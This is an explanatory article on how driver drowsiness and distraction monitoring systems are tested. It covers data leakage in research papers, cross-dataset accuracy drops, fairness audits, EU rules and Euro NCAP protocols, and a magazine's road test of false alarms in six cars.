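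Testing on altered copies of training pictures is another risk. Madduri and Chirra (2026), in *A Hybrid Deep Feature Fusion and Stacked Classifier Network*, report 99.08% accuracy at sorting face pictures into eight categories, such as yawning or looking left. They enlarged their collection to 41,094 pictures by rotating, mirroring and brightening the originals, and seem to have split it into training and test data afterwards. If so, a picture could be in the training data and its mirror image in the test data.

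Leakage also affects research outside driver monitoring. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

### How far accuracy falls

Results on NTHU-DDD, a widely used collection of driver videos from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, range from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing. In *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning*, Zaman, Chatterjee and Sharma (2025) report 99.6% accuracy, with 48 mistakes on 13,312 test images. They don't explain how they divided the images into training and test sets, but 54.2% of the test images show drowsy drivers, the same share as in the full set. This match suggests that they split the images at random, because holding out whole drivers would probably have made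 the shares differ.

The test may also have involved very few people. Zaman and colleagues describe a dataset of 36 people, but the 66,521 images they used seem to be a small part of it. Ajayi and colleagues downloaded a subset with almost the same number of drowsy images, 36,023 compared with 36,030, and found four drivers in it.

Ajayi and colleagues trained their software on three of the four drivers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each driver had been tested. Their best average accuracy was 57.6%, while calling every case drowsy would have scored about 53%. The version they studied most closely averaged 55.6%, and for two of the four drivers it did worse than always answering "drowsy". Its sensitivity ranged from 56% for one driver to 94% for another, but more than half of its "drowsy" answers for the driver with 94% sensitivity were wrong.

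The split does not explain the whole gap between 99.6% and 57.6%, because the two systems also used different inputs. Zaman and colleagues' network used pictures of the whole face, whereas Ajayi and colleagues used only measurements of eyelid opening over a second or less. To measure the effect of the split properly, researchers need to test the same method with both kinds of split. Thoret and colleagues did this with their voice software, and its balanced accuracy fell from 77% on women in the training data to 56% on new women.

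The drop for distraction can be much smaller. In *Driver Distraction Identification with an Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Eraqi, Saad and colleagues (2019) photographed 44 drivers in ten postures, such as drinking or texting. Two of their networks scored 93.65% and 95.17% on a random split. Their full system, which combines several networks, scored 90% when trained on 38 drivers and tested on the other six. The drop for a single network could be larger, because the combination should be stronger than its parts. Other researchers have kept to a random split. *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019) notes that this dataset's predefined split has the same drivers in the training and test sets, but uses it because the best earlier results used it.

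The drop is probably smaller for distraction because a phone at the ear looks much the same whoever is holding it, while drowsiness changes faces in small ways that differ from person to person. A random split is still a bad idea for distraction. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020) used 22,424 images of only 26 drivers, collected by the American insurer State Farm. The results from a random split seemed too good, so the researchers held out five drivers instead.

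*C-DIRA* (2025) uses the same State Farm images and acknowledges that the same drivers may appear in both parts of its split. It says the collection has no driver identities, but the 2020 paper describes a file that lists them. Instead of splitting by driver, *C-DIRA* groups similar-looking images into clusters and holds out one cluster at a time. This is better than a purely random split, but two clusters could contain the same driver in different light.

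Testing on people whose data the system already has is reasonable if the finished system will learn its owner's habits. In *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2020), Kundinger, Sofra and Riener found that the wrist-sensor software scored over 92% mainly when it already had data from the same person. A car could reach similar accuracy after a few trips, but only if it had a record of when its owner had been drowsy. The training and test data would also have to come from different drives, because data from later in a trip isn't available when the trip starts.

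### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The camera, its position and the lighting can change along with the driver. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) measured the combined effect of these changes on six small networks that classify eyes as open or closed. The networks were trained on near-infrared images of 26 people from the MRL Eye dataset. Their macro-F1 scores were between 0.957 and 0.979 on five other people from the same dataset, but between 0.207 and 0.777 on RT-BENE, which contains colour recordings of 14 people in more natural conditions.

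The ranking of the six networks also changed. MobileNetV3-Large was the best on MRL Eye, but DeiT-Tiny was the best on RT-BENE. ShuffleNetV2 classified 81% of the open-eye frames in RT-BENE as blinks, a failure that its score of 0.957 on MRL Eye did not predict.

| Network | Macro-F1, MRL Eye | Macro-F1, RT-BENE | Balanced accuracy, MRL Eye | Balanced accuracy, RT-BENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 98% | 92% |
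| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 94% | 59% |

F1 exaggerates the drop in DeiT-Tiny's performance. Only 4% of the RT-BENE frames are blinks, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces more false detections than there are real blinks. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common blinks are, fell by only six points. The labels also mark different things, closed eyes in MRL Eye and blinks in RT-BENE, so some of the errors may come from the difference in definitions.

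Florez-Zela then trained new copies of the networks on RT-BENE, again testing them on people who were not in the training data. ShuffleNetV2 improved most. Its rate of false blinks fell by 70 percentage points, but the share of real blinks it missed rose by 11 points. Three of the six networks showed no clear improvement. Collecting data from the new camera is therefore worth trying, but the engineer has to check both kinds of error again afterwards.

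*T-MASK* (2025) notes that two earlier projects on recognising drivers' activities found significant drops in performance when the test video came from a different camera angle. More encouragingly, Lerch and colleagues found that a vision-language model they trained on descriptions from one driver dataset worked well on activities in another.

### What the main datasets contain

The datasets themselves limit what a test can show. The table is based mainly on a comparison by Bodaghi and colleagues, who made UL-DD.

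| Dataset | People | Setting | State | Labels | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTHU-DDD | 36 | Simulator game | Acted drowsiness | Drowsy or not, and behaviours such as yawning | Infrared video |
| YawDD | 107 | Parked car | Acted yawning | Normal, talking or yawning | Video |
| UTA-RLDD | 60 | Various places, not driving | Real drowsiness | Alert, low vigilance or drowsy | Colour video |
| DROZY | 14 | Laboratory, not driving | Real drowsiness | Sleepiness every ten minutes | Infrared video, brain, eye, heart and muscle signals |
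| SEED-VIG | 23 | Simulator game | Real drowsiness | Vigilance score | Brain and eye signals |
| SUST-DDD | 19 | Road | Real drowsiness | Viewers' votes on ten-second clips | Phone video |
| Eraqi and colleagues' dataset | 44 | Five cars | Distraction | Ten postures | Colour pictures |
| UL-DD | 19 | Truck simulator | Real drowsiness | KSS every four minutes | Video, vehicle data, grip, wrist motion and body signals |
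| *InCarEmo* | 25 | Parked cars | Acted fatigue and distraction | Experts' label for each clip | Colour and infrared video, speech |

Drowsiness is often acted in recordings because real drowsiness is dangerous to record. *Drivers Drowsiness Detection using Condition-Adaptive Representation Learning Framework* (2019) gives this reason for using NTHU-DDD, whose participants sat in a car seat and played a racing game. Software that learns to recognise acted drowsiness can still miss real drowsiness, because someone asked to look sleepy will probably yawn widely and let their head drop, while a driver fighting sleep may sit upright and stare.

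*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that real drivers choose when to do something else, whereas experimenters usually make them do artificial tasks at set times. Glances and steering during staged distraction could therefore look quite different from those in everyday driving, because a driver told to text on cue may do it in a bend instead of waiting for a red light.

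UL-DD contains no acted behavior, and its 1,400 minutes of driving, recorded in 40-minute sessions, include gradual changes. That makes it more useful than most older collections for studying combinations of signals. However, 15 of its 19 participants were men and all were between 25 and 40, so it provides no evidence about older drivers. Three people completed only one session, so researchers can compare the two conditions in only 16 people.

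None of the datasets in the table combines video, vehicle motion and speech. UL-DD has no speech, and *InCarEmo* has no vehicle motion. UTDrive, a 2007 project on driver behaviour and speech in vehicles, may have all three.

Even a properly divided dataset can be too small to give reliable results. *InCarEmo* kept its test participants out of the training data, but they were 10% of 25 people, which is only two or three. Its fatigue clips last 26 minutes in total, and a tenth of its 230 clips would be 23. One person who is unusually easy or hard to classify could therefore change the 84.6% fatigue accuracy considerably.

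### Accuracy ranges from 2022

*A Review of Recent Developments in Driver Drowsiness Detection Systems*, published in 2022, collected the accuracies reported in earlier research. They ranged from 72% to 99.6% for systems that used images and from 79% to 99% for hybrids, while some systems that used vehicle data scored as low as 62%. These ranges don't show that cameras are better than steering sensors or that hybrids are the safest choice.

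The difficulty of the detection task varies widely between studies. An image-based system may only have to tell open eyes from closed ones, while a steering-based system has to estimate how sleepy the driver is. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) says that severe drowsiness is easier to detect than slight drowsiness, and that accuracy tends to fall as researchers add more levels of drowsiness. It also found that studies often put the same people in the training and test data. Studies also differ in how many people they test. Among the image-based studies that AL-Quraishi and colleagues list, one tested five people in a simulator and another tested 30 in real cars.

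A detector's accuracy can vary widely with the dataset and the number of categories. Madduri and Chirra cite a detector by Lamouchi and colleagues that was 82% accurate at separating alert from drowsy people in UTA-RLDD. Adding a middle category lowered its accuracy to 61%, although the accuracy expected from guessing would also fall, from 50% to 33% if the categories were equal in size. On DROZY, it was 90% accurate. The 29-point gap between its best and worst results is slightly wider than the range for image systems in the 2022 review. To rank cameras, steering sensors and hybrids, researchers would have to test them on the same drives with the same labels.

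### Unequal performance between groups

An average can also hide large differences between drivers. Lamprou and colleagues presented an audit of six drowsiness detectors at a conference in 2026. According to *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, an account from ALFIE, the European research project behind the audit, five of the models were publicly available and the researchers had made the sixth. They tested each model on full camera frames and on cropped faces, which gave 12 combinations. The test set had about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, and half of the images showed drowsy drivers.

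Five people labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity, perceived gender, glasses and facial hair. In every combination, the highest and lowest F1 scores among ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points out of 100. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the groups with the lowest scores. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a difference not visible in its overall accuracy.

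Detection was worse for drivers with glasses in nine of the 12 combinations, which is unsurprising because glasses can hide the eyes. It was better for drivers with beards in nine, although a beard can't make drowsiness easier to see. Lamprou and colleagues suspect that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training pictures. They also found that the two models with the best average fairness scores performed close to chance, so a small gap between groups is useful only if the detector is also accurate.

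These gaps are large enough to worry carmakers, but the audit doesn't measure how unfair production systems are. It tested mostly public models rather than the software in cars, and it used still images, in which a blink can look like a microsleep. The ethnicity labels record the labellers' perceptions, which may differ from how the drivers would describe themselves. If one group's images came mainly from one dataset, that dataset's camera or lighting could also account for part of the gap.

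Another problem with the F1 gaps is that F1 changes with the share of drowsy images in each group. Suppose a detector catches 80% of drowsy cases and wrongly flags 20% of alert ones in every group. Its F1 is 0.80 in a group where half the images are drowsy and 0.62 in a group where a fifth are, an 18-point gap even though the detector treats both groups identically. The test set was balanced overall, but the individual ethnic groups may not have been. The difference between women and men in missed drowsiness is stronger evidence, since it is based only on drowsy drivers.

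### A better test

Deans and colleagues found no technical standards for testing these systems and validating them in the real world, apart from the official tests that regulators and rating schemes set. A carmaker or fleet could still run a much more informative test than those in most papers.

A test on unseen drivers should divide the drivers into training and test groups before anyone cuts the recordings into frames or makes altered copies. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for recognising driving styles, is a good example. It uses 212 drivers for training, 45 for choosing settings and 45 for the test. It also compares different drivers of the same vehicle model, so that software can't recognise a driver by the car. Another 53 drivers are used to test how well software adapts to a new person, and the data it adapts on always comes from a different drive than the test data.

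The engineers should fix the warning threshold and the pass marks before they see the test results. Florez-Zela did this with his six eye-state networks. Each had to process a pair of eyes within 33 milliseconds on a small computer, and to recognise at least half of the open eyes and at least half of the blinks in every noisy, blurred or altered version of the RT-BENE pictures. None met both requirements, and he reported this instead of relaxing the limits.

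Some of the test data needs to come from genuinely drowsy drivers. A closed track with a safety observer and a second brake, like the one Anderson and colleagues used, suits severe drowsiness. Night drives on the road can add milder cases if a second person can take control. The reference for the driver's true state has to be independent of the signal being tested.

Most of the test driving should be long and ordinary, because that is where false alarms matter. It should include singing, eating, laughing, mirror checks and bad roads, and the difficult minutes should be kept in. If a system gives no false alarms in 30 hours, its true rate is probably below one every ten hours, with 95% confidence. That assumes the hours are representative, so 30 drivers for an hour each would be better evidence than one driver for 30 hours.

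Confidence intervals, which show how far a result might be off by chance, also have to treat each driver as one unit. Suppose ten test drivers each have 100 drowsy minutes, and the system catches 90% of them for eight drivers but only 40% for the other two. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. Treating the 1,000 minutes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 78–82%. Using the ten drivers' separate results gives about 65–95%, a much more realistic range for how the system would perform on other people. Florez-Zela used a related method, repeatedly drawing whole participants at random instead of single pictures and recalculating the result each time.

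Testers should then break the results down by age, gender, skin tone, glasses and lighting, and report missed detections and false alarms separately. They should also check combinations, because a system may handle both darkness and glasses by day, but not glasses under passing headlights. Each group needs enough people, since a system that worked for all 20 drivers in a group could still fail for up to 14% of such drivers, at 95% confidence.

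Finally, the engineers should switch off each sensor in turn and repeat the test without retraining the software, as *DriveDNA* does with groups of signals. A car with a camera, steering data and a microphone would need three runs, each without one of them, and a fourth with lane centring on. For each run, the engineers should report how often the system gives no estimate, along with its missed detections and false alarms. Otherwise, a system that stopped giving estimates whenever the camera failed would appear to have become better at avoiding false alarms.

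## What laws and safety ratings require

A carmaker can sell a monitoring system in the European Union once it passes a much easier test than the one just described. EU law sets a minimum standard for every new car, and Euro NCAP awards extra points to cars that exceed it. Neither sets a firm limit on false alarms.

### The EU drowsiness rule

The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.4.2021* (2021) gives starting dates of July 2022 for new types of vehicle and July 2024 for all new vehicles. The rule covers cars, vans, lorries and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h.

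The car has to warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. The system has to analyse signals from the vehicle, and the European Commission recommends using steering or lane position. Other measurements, such as the driver's heart rate, can support these, but a camera isn't required.

The system has to switch on above 70 km/h and then work from 65 to 130 km/h. It only has to work on multi-lane roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane, so a system that doesn't work in town can comply. Drivers can turn off the warnings but not the system itself, and the warnings come back on when they next start the car.

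The carmaker runs the main test, in a simulator or on the road. The test needs at least ten participants who did not help develop the system, and each must have at least one drowsy episode. Participants rate their own drowsiness about every five minutes. The carmaker calculates the system's sensitivity for each participant and averages the results.

The system passes if it meets either of two criteria:

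- The average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% on an open road.
- The lower bound of a 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road.

The Commission prefers the second criterion because it is meant to ensure the system works for nearly everyone, but carmakers can choose the first. It justifies the low pass marks by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and differences in how drowsiness affects people. This justification was reasonable for steering-based systems in 2021, since steering is a weak signal of drowsiness on real roads.

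The scoring rules also make it easier for the system to score well. A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is 7 or higher, even though the system only has to warn at 8. If a driver's ratings go 7, 8, 7 and the system gives no warning, the carmaker can record the lack of a warning as correct and mark it as an outlier.

The test also excludes results from the system's learning phase, for up to 30 minutes after the system becomes active. A nurse driving home for 25 minutes on the motorway after a night shift could arrive before the tested period begins.

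An independent technical service then checks the carmaker's documents and runs at least one test that the carmaker designed. The system passes if it gives one warning. If it gives none, the technical service may repeat the test up to twice. Passing confirms that the warning works but provides almost no evidence of how often the system detects drowsiness.

### Ten drivers, five warnings

Suppose a carmaker tests ten people, the minimum allowed, in a simulator. Each person has one drowsy episode, and the system detects five of the ten episodes. Sensitivity is then 100% for five participants and 0% for the other five, so the average is 50% and the system passes.

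The second criterion is closer. The standard deviation of the ten results is 52.7%, and dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of 16.7%. An ordinary 90% confidence interval for the average then has a lower bound of:

50% − 1.645 × 16.7% = 23%

That is just above 20%. The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution. The t-distribution, which is better for small samples, would give 19%, just below the pass mark. The system would still pass because its average is high enough.

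According to the regulation, the second criterion means that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%, but a confidence interval for an average can't show that. In this example, the ordinary lower bound is above 20% even though, for half the participants, the system missed their only drowsy episode.

Ten episodes are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If a system catches five of the ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Passing in a simulator takes at least five catches, so a system that catches only 30% of episodes on average would pass about 15% of the time. Passing on an open road takes only four, so the same system would pass about 35% of the time.

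False alarms don't affect whether a system passes, because the acceptance criteria use only sensitivity. The regulation defines false positives and requires carmakers to "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving, but it sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that displayed a drowsiness warning every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would catch every lasting episode of drowsiness and easily exceed the 40% sensitivity threshold, while giving an alert driver 12 false alarms an hour. An approval authority could still object to such a system under the general requirement to minimise errors.

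Carmakers can leave out participants who never had a drowsy episode, which makes this worse because those participants are the best ones for measuring false alarms.

### Looking down for 3.5 seconds

A separate EU rule on visual distraction, Regulation 2023/2590, has applied to all new vehicles since July 2026. *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the car to detect when the driver looks into a zone that starts 30 degrees below eye level, which typically includes the lap, the gear lever and the lower part of the dashboard. The zone normally excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side.

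| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

Carmakers can delay the warning by another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have listed in advance. A car at 50 km/h could then travel 69 metres before the driver is warned.

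These limits are lenient, since the risk of a crash or near-crash already rises sharply after two seconds of looking away. But a two-second limit would also trigger warnings for many drivers who are adjusting the heating, so 3.5 seconds is a defensible compromise for a warning that every new car must have.

The bigger gap is repeated short glances, because the rule requires a warning only for one long look. The timer must not restart because of a measurement error or a very brief flick of the eyes, but a driver who reads a message in two-second glances, looking properly at the road in between, may never get a warning. A phone held up against the windscreen is outside the zone. Carmakers can add warnings for these cases, or for cognitive distraction, but don't have to.

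To test the system, a driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, including each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, once at 20–35 km/h and once at 50–65 km/h. The warning must come within 6.5 seconds at the lower speeds and 4 seconds at the higher ones, including half a second for measurement error. If it doesn't, the testers can repeat the test for that place up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats.

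These repeats make the test much easier. A system that misses one look in five at random would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time, so it would pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. Real errors are less random, and a system that can never detect the driver looking at the left knee would fail, so the test is good at finding blind spots.

The official EU test needs only one driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache. The carmaker must provide separate evidence that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but the rule sets no pass mark for that evidence. The rule also requires carmakers to minimise false positives but sets no limit on them, and the official test records only missed warnings.

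### What earns points from Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's requirements go much further. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 25 points for driver monitoring, 15 of them for distraction and 10 for drowsiness, other impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness. It uses these definitions:

| State | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3–4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Glances away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
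| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the KSS |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1–2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

The protocol distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Carmakers can earn points for detecting each separately, which gives them a reason to track the eyes, which is harder than tracking the head. They can earn separate points for detecting phone use, including when the driver holds the phone in front of the windscreen or the instruments.

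Much of the score depends on what the car does besides warning the driver. When the driver is drowsy, a warning earns at most half a point, while making the collision and lane-keeping systems react earlier earns 1.5 points. When the driver looks at a mirror for too long, the car earns points for preparing to brake earlier but not for a warning, which is sensible because few drivers would tolerate a chime for checking a mirror.

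The July 2026 version also allows a car that both warns and intervenes to stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. That should make the system less annoying, but a driver who keeps texting might get only one warning from a highly rated car, unless the law requires more.

To earn any Euro NCAP points, the system must work for drivers from their late teens to age 80, all skin types, and eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It must also work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day. If very dark sunglasses or a hat stop it from working, it must tell the driver within ten seconds. This prevents the car from presenting an unknown driver state as alert, at least for the obstructions on Euro NCAP's list.

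### Recommended levels and false alerts per year

Carmakers send Euro NCAP a dossier of their own test results. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (bulletin SD 201, 2025) recommends a sensitivity and a false alert rate for each driver state. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates, taking a year as 300 hours of driving, or about 50 minutes a day.

| State | Sensitivity | False alerts per hour | False alerts per year | Hours without a false alert needed to confirm the rate |
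|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 60–80% | 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Short distraction | 60% | 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 150 | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 3 | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 0.3 | 3,000 |

If a system produced false alerts at exactly these rates, each for a separate event, its driver would get about 200 a year. Three-quarters would be for drowsiness, one every two hours of driving. The stricter rates for sleep and unresponsiveness make sense because a car may try to stop if the system wrongly classifies the driver as unconscious.

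The levels are "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria", according to the bulletin. The November 2024 draft of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) was stricter, requiring carmakers to show a minimum sensitivity to get any points for a state and a higher one for full points. For drowsiness, these thresholds were 40% and 60%. The current protocol only requires carmakers to report their sensitivity. The draft also defined drowsiness as KSS 7 or above, a step earlier than the final version.

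The definition of a false alert is also lenient, because an alert is false only if it doesn't fit the carmaker's own definition of distraction. A warning after two seconds is false if the system is supposed to warn after three. But if the carmaker defines a three-second look at a mirror as distraction, a warning about it is correct even if the driver finds it unhelpful.

The bulletin suggests testing for 30 to 100 hours by day and the same again at night, which is too little driving to confirm that a system meets the recommended rate of 0.01 false microsleep alerts an hour. If a carmaker records 100 hours without a false alert, and false alerts occur independently, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03 an hour. The full 200 hours would lower the bound only to 0.015.

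The bulletin also suggests using few drivers for the false-alert drives, with an indicative count of one person for each age group, each pair of skin types and each range of eyelid openings. A carmaker following this would have some evidence that the system can work for such people, but could not estimate a false alert rate for any group.

For heavy vehicles, Euro NCAP's *Occupant Monitoring Test Protocol* describes a simpler approach to systems that monitor the driver indirectly, through signals such as steering. The approach relies on a dossier rather than a formal test, and aims to reward systems that are more sensitive than the law requires and produce few false detections.

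### How the laboratory checks the carmaker's results

Euro NCAP's laboratories repeat only part of the carmaker's dossier. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires them to choose at random at least half of the places where the carmaker says the system can detect a distracted gaze, excluding mirrors and other driving-related places. A test driver looks at each one while wearing a randomly chosen accessory, such as a cap, a face mask or dark sunglasses. This is harder than the EU's test, in which the driver's face is uncovered.

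In the microsleep test, the driver closes their eyes for up to four seconds with their head upright, and in the sleep test for up to seven. These tests check the timing well, but the driver is acting and their head never drops. The laboratory also avoids driving towards or away from direct sun, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out one of the worst conditions for a camera. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's evidence, though it can also investigate for itself.

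The most useful check on false alarms is a drive on public roads. The test driver notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert while looking at the road or a drowsiness alert while feeling wide awake. Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points if it finds serious problems with driver acceptance. This gives carmakers a reason to avoid annoying systems, but the procedure sets no minimum driving time and no maximum number of false alerts. A short drive would probably expose a system that gives several false alerts an hour, but not one that gives a false microsleep alert every 30 hours.

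### Assisted and automated driving

Different rules apply when the car does some of the driving. UN Regulation 171, from 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its original version required a warning once the driver had looked away for five seconds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating the safeguards on such systems that year. Its criteria call for both audible and visual alerts within ten seconds if the driver looks away or their hands aren't ready to take the wheel. Within 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind of alert or begin slowing down.

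| Rule or rating | Longest single look away before a warning | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction rule | 3.5 seconds | 97 metres |
| Euro NCAP | 3–4 seconds | 83–111 metres |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | 5 seconds | 139 metres |
| IIHS | 10 seconds | 278 metres |

The limits are longer for assisted driving, perhaps because the car can hold its lane and distance while the driver looks away. But when the car can't handle a hazard, such as a stopped lorry it fails to detect, the driver's attention matters just as much as in an ordinary car.

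The EU's distraction rule lets a carmaker switch off the ordinary distraction system while assisted driving is on, provided the assistance has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". Because a different rule then applies, the driver could have more time to look away.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. The car must then check that the driver is available to take over, by detecting at least two signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it can't find them, it must warn the driver at once and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, ask the driver to take over. The check should catch a driver who falls asleep but may pass one who is reading a book. Drowsy people also blink and move, so availability is a much lower standard than alertness.

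In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted common safety requirements for automated driving systems and a shared method for validating them, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Nobody has to stay awake in a vehicle whose system never needs a human to take over.

### China, the UN and the United States

China's 2022 recommended national standard for attention monitoring provides for tests with a robot in the driver's seat. A robot can repeat an eye closure or head turn exactly, so testers can compare cars fairly, but it can't become drowsy. The European Commission rejected a purely machine-based test for its drowsiness rule because no programmable machine can fully reproduce the behaviour that steering-based systems need to detect. Robots are therefore well suited to testing rules about eye closure or head angle, but not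 rules about gradual drowsiness.

The EU's two rules are also becoming international ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation 182 on drowsiness is based on the 2021 EU rule (*Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*), and Regulation 183 is based on the EU's distraction rule (*Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*). The UN forum adopted both in March 2026 by 35 votes to none. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026), dated 25 June, gave 20 October 2026 as their expected date of entry into force.

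Countries that apply a UN Regulation accept each other's approvals, so a carmaker can test once and sell in many markets. These countries don't automatically have to make the system compulsory. There is already pressure to strengthen the drowsiness rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists an October 2025 Australian paper on improvements for the rule's next series.

The United States has concentrated on impairment, especially from alcohol. A 2021 law required the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to mandate technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule, having published only an early request for comments in January 2024.

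False alarms are a much bigger problem for a system that can stop people from driving. If it wrongly blocked a sober driver on one trip in a thousand, someone who makes two trips a day would be stranded about every 16 months, perhaps on the way to a hospital.

### Identifying drivers and keeping data

Both EU rules limit the information a monitoring system can use about the people in the car. The drowsiness system must work without biometric information, including facial recognition. The distraction rule, which is clearer about cameras, allows a system to use video of the driver's face to measure where they are looking, but not to identify them.

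Both systems may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function, and must do so within a "closed-loop system". Neither rule's technical annex defines that term, but it presumably means that the data stays in the car's monitoring system and isn't available for other purposes. Any processing of personal data must also follow the EU's general data-protection law.

These limits make personal calibration harder, because a system that can't recognise its driver has to learn a new baseline on every trip. The distraction rule allows up to a minute of driving for this, and Euro NCAP allows up to ten minutes for drowsiness and other impairment. Letting drivers choose a stored profile, as many cars do for seat positions, might avoid the relearning without facial recognition. The carmaker would still have to justify keeping the data.

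The same limits protect drivers from employers or insurers who want a record of every sign of tiredness, but also make the system's errors harder to study. To find out why a system gave a false alarm, engineers need the video or measurements from just before it. To find missed detections, they need recordings from times when the system gave no alarm. A carmaker can collect this data from volunteers under a separate agreement, but can't automatically collect it from every customer's car.

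## False alarms and missed detections on the road

Carmakers and fleet operators hold most of the data on how often installed systems are wrong, but they publish very little of it. In 2025, Deans and colleagues looked for standardized accuracy tests of marketed systems and found none. They also found no independent performance data for the systems that fleets add to their vehicles. The few public tests are small, and most measure either false alarms or missed detections, but not both.

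### Six new cars on a ten-mile loop

*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), by the British car magazine What Car?, reports one of the few tests of both false alarms and missed detections. Testers drove each of six recently launched cars twice round a ten-mile loop meant to represent rural main roads and country lanes. On the first lap, the driver watched the road as much as possible, so any distraction warning was false. On the second lap, the driver deliberately looked at the touchscreen, leaned towards it, looked out of the side window and looked down, for up to five seconds each time.

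| Car | False distraction alerts on the first lap | Response on the second lap |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-80 | 0 | Warned after 3 seconds of looking down or sideways, but not for a 3-second look at the touchscreen |
| Lexus LBX | 0 | Warned after 4 seconds |
| Kia EV3 | 0 | Warned after 3 seconds |
| Volvo EX30 | 0 | Warned after 3 seconds |
| MG HS | 2 | Warned after about 3 seconds, or 2 for a sideways look |
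| Leapmotor C10 | 3 | No warning for 3-second looks at the touchscreen or the driver's lap |

The four laps without false alerts are weak evidence that false alerts are rare. At an average of 40 mph, a lap takes 15 minutes, and a system that gives no false alerts in 15 minutes could still give up to 12 an hour, at 95% confidence. Euro NCAP recommends no more than one false distraction alert in 20 hours.

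The two bad results are more informative. Even allowing for chance, two false alerts in 15 minutes suggest a rate of at least 1 an hour, and three suggest at least 2.5 an hour. These minimum rates are 20 and 50 times the recommended level.

EU law allows 3.5 seconds before a warning, which makes the Leapmotor's lack of a warning on the second lap less serious than it looks. The Mazda also gave no warning during a three-second look at its touchscreen, and What Car? counted that in its favour.

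A much longer road test is feasible. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* describes how testers now drive each model more than 2,000 kilometres in at least three countries to check its speed-limit assistance, and log every reaction. Driving 2,000 kilometres at an average of 80 km/h takes 25 hours. If the testers also logged false distraction alerts, a car that gave none in that time would probably have a true rate below one every eight hours.

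### What sets off false alarms

The MG and the Leapmotor gave five false alerts between them, and four had an obvious trigger. Two came when the driver glanced to the side before a manoeuvre or a junction. The other two came when the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel, so one alert had led to another. The fifth, in the Leapmotor, came while the driver was looking at the road.

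False alarms from sideways glances are avoidable. The EU's distraction rule doesn't normally require a warning when a driver looks through the side window. Many carmakers add one anyway, perhaps because Euro NCAP gives points for detecting any long look away from the road. A system with this warning has to recognise junctions, where drivers need to look sideways.

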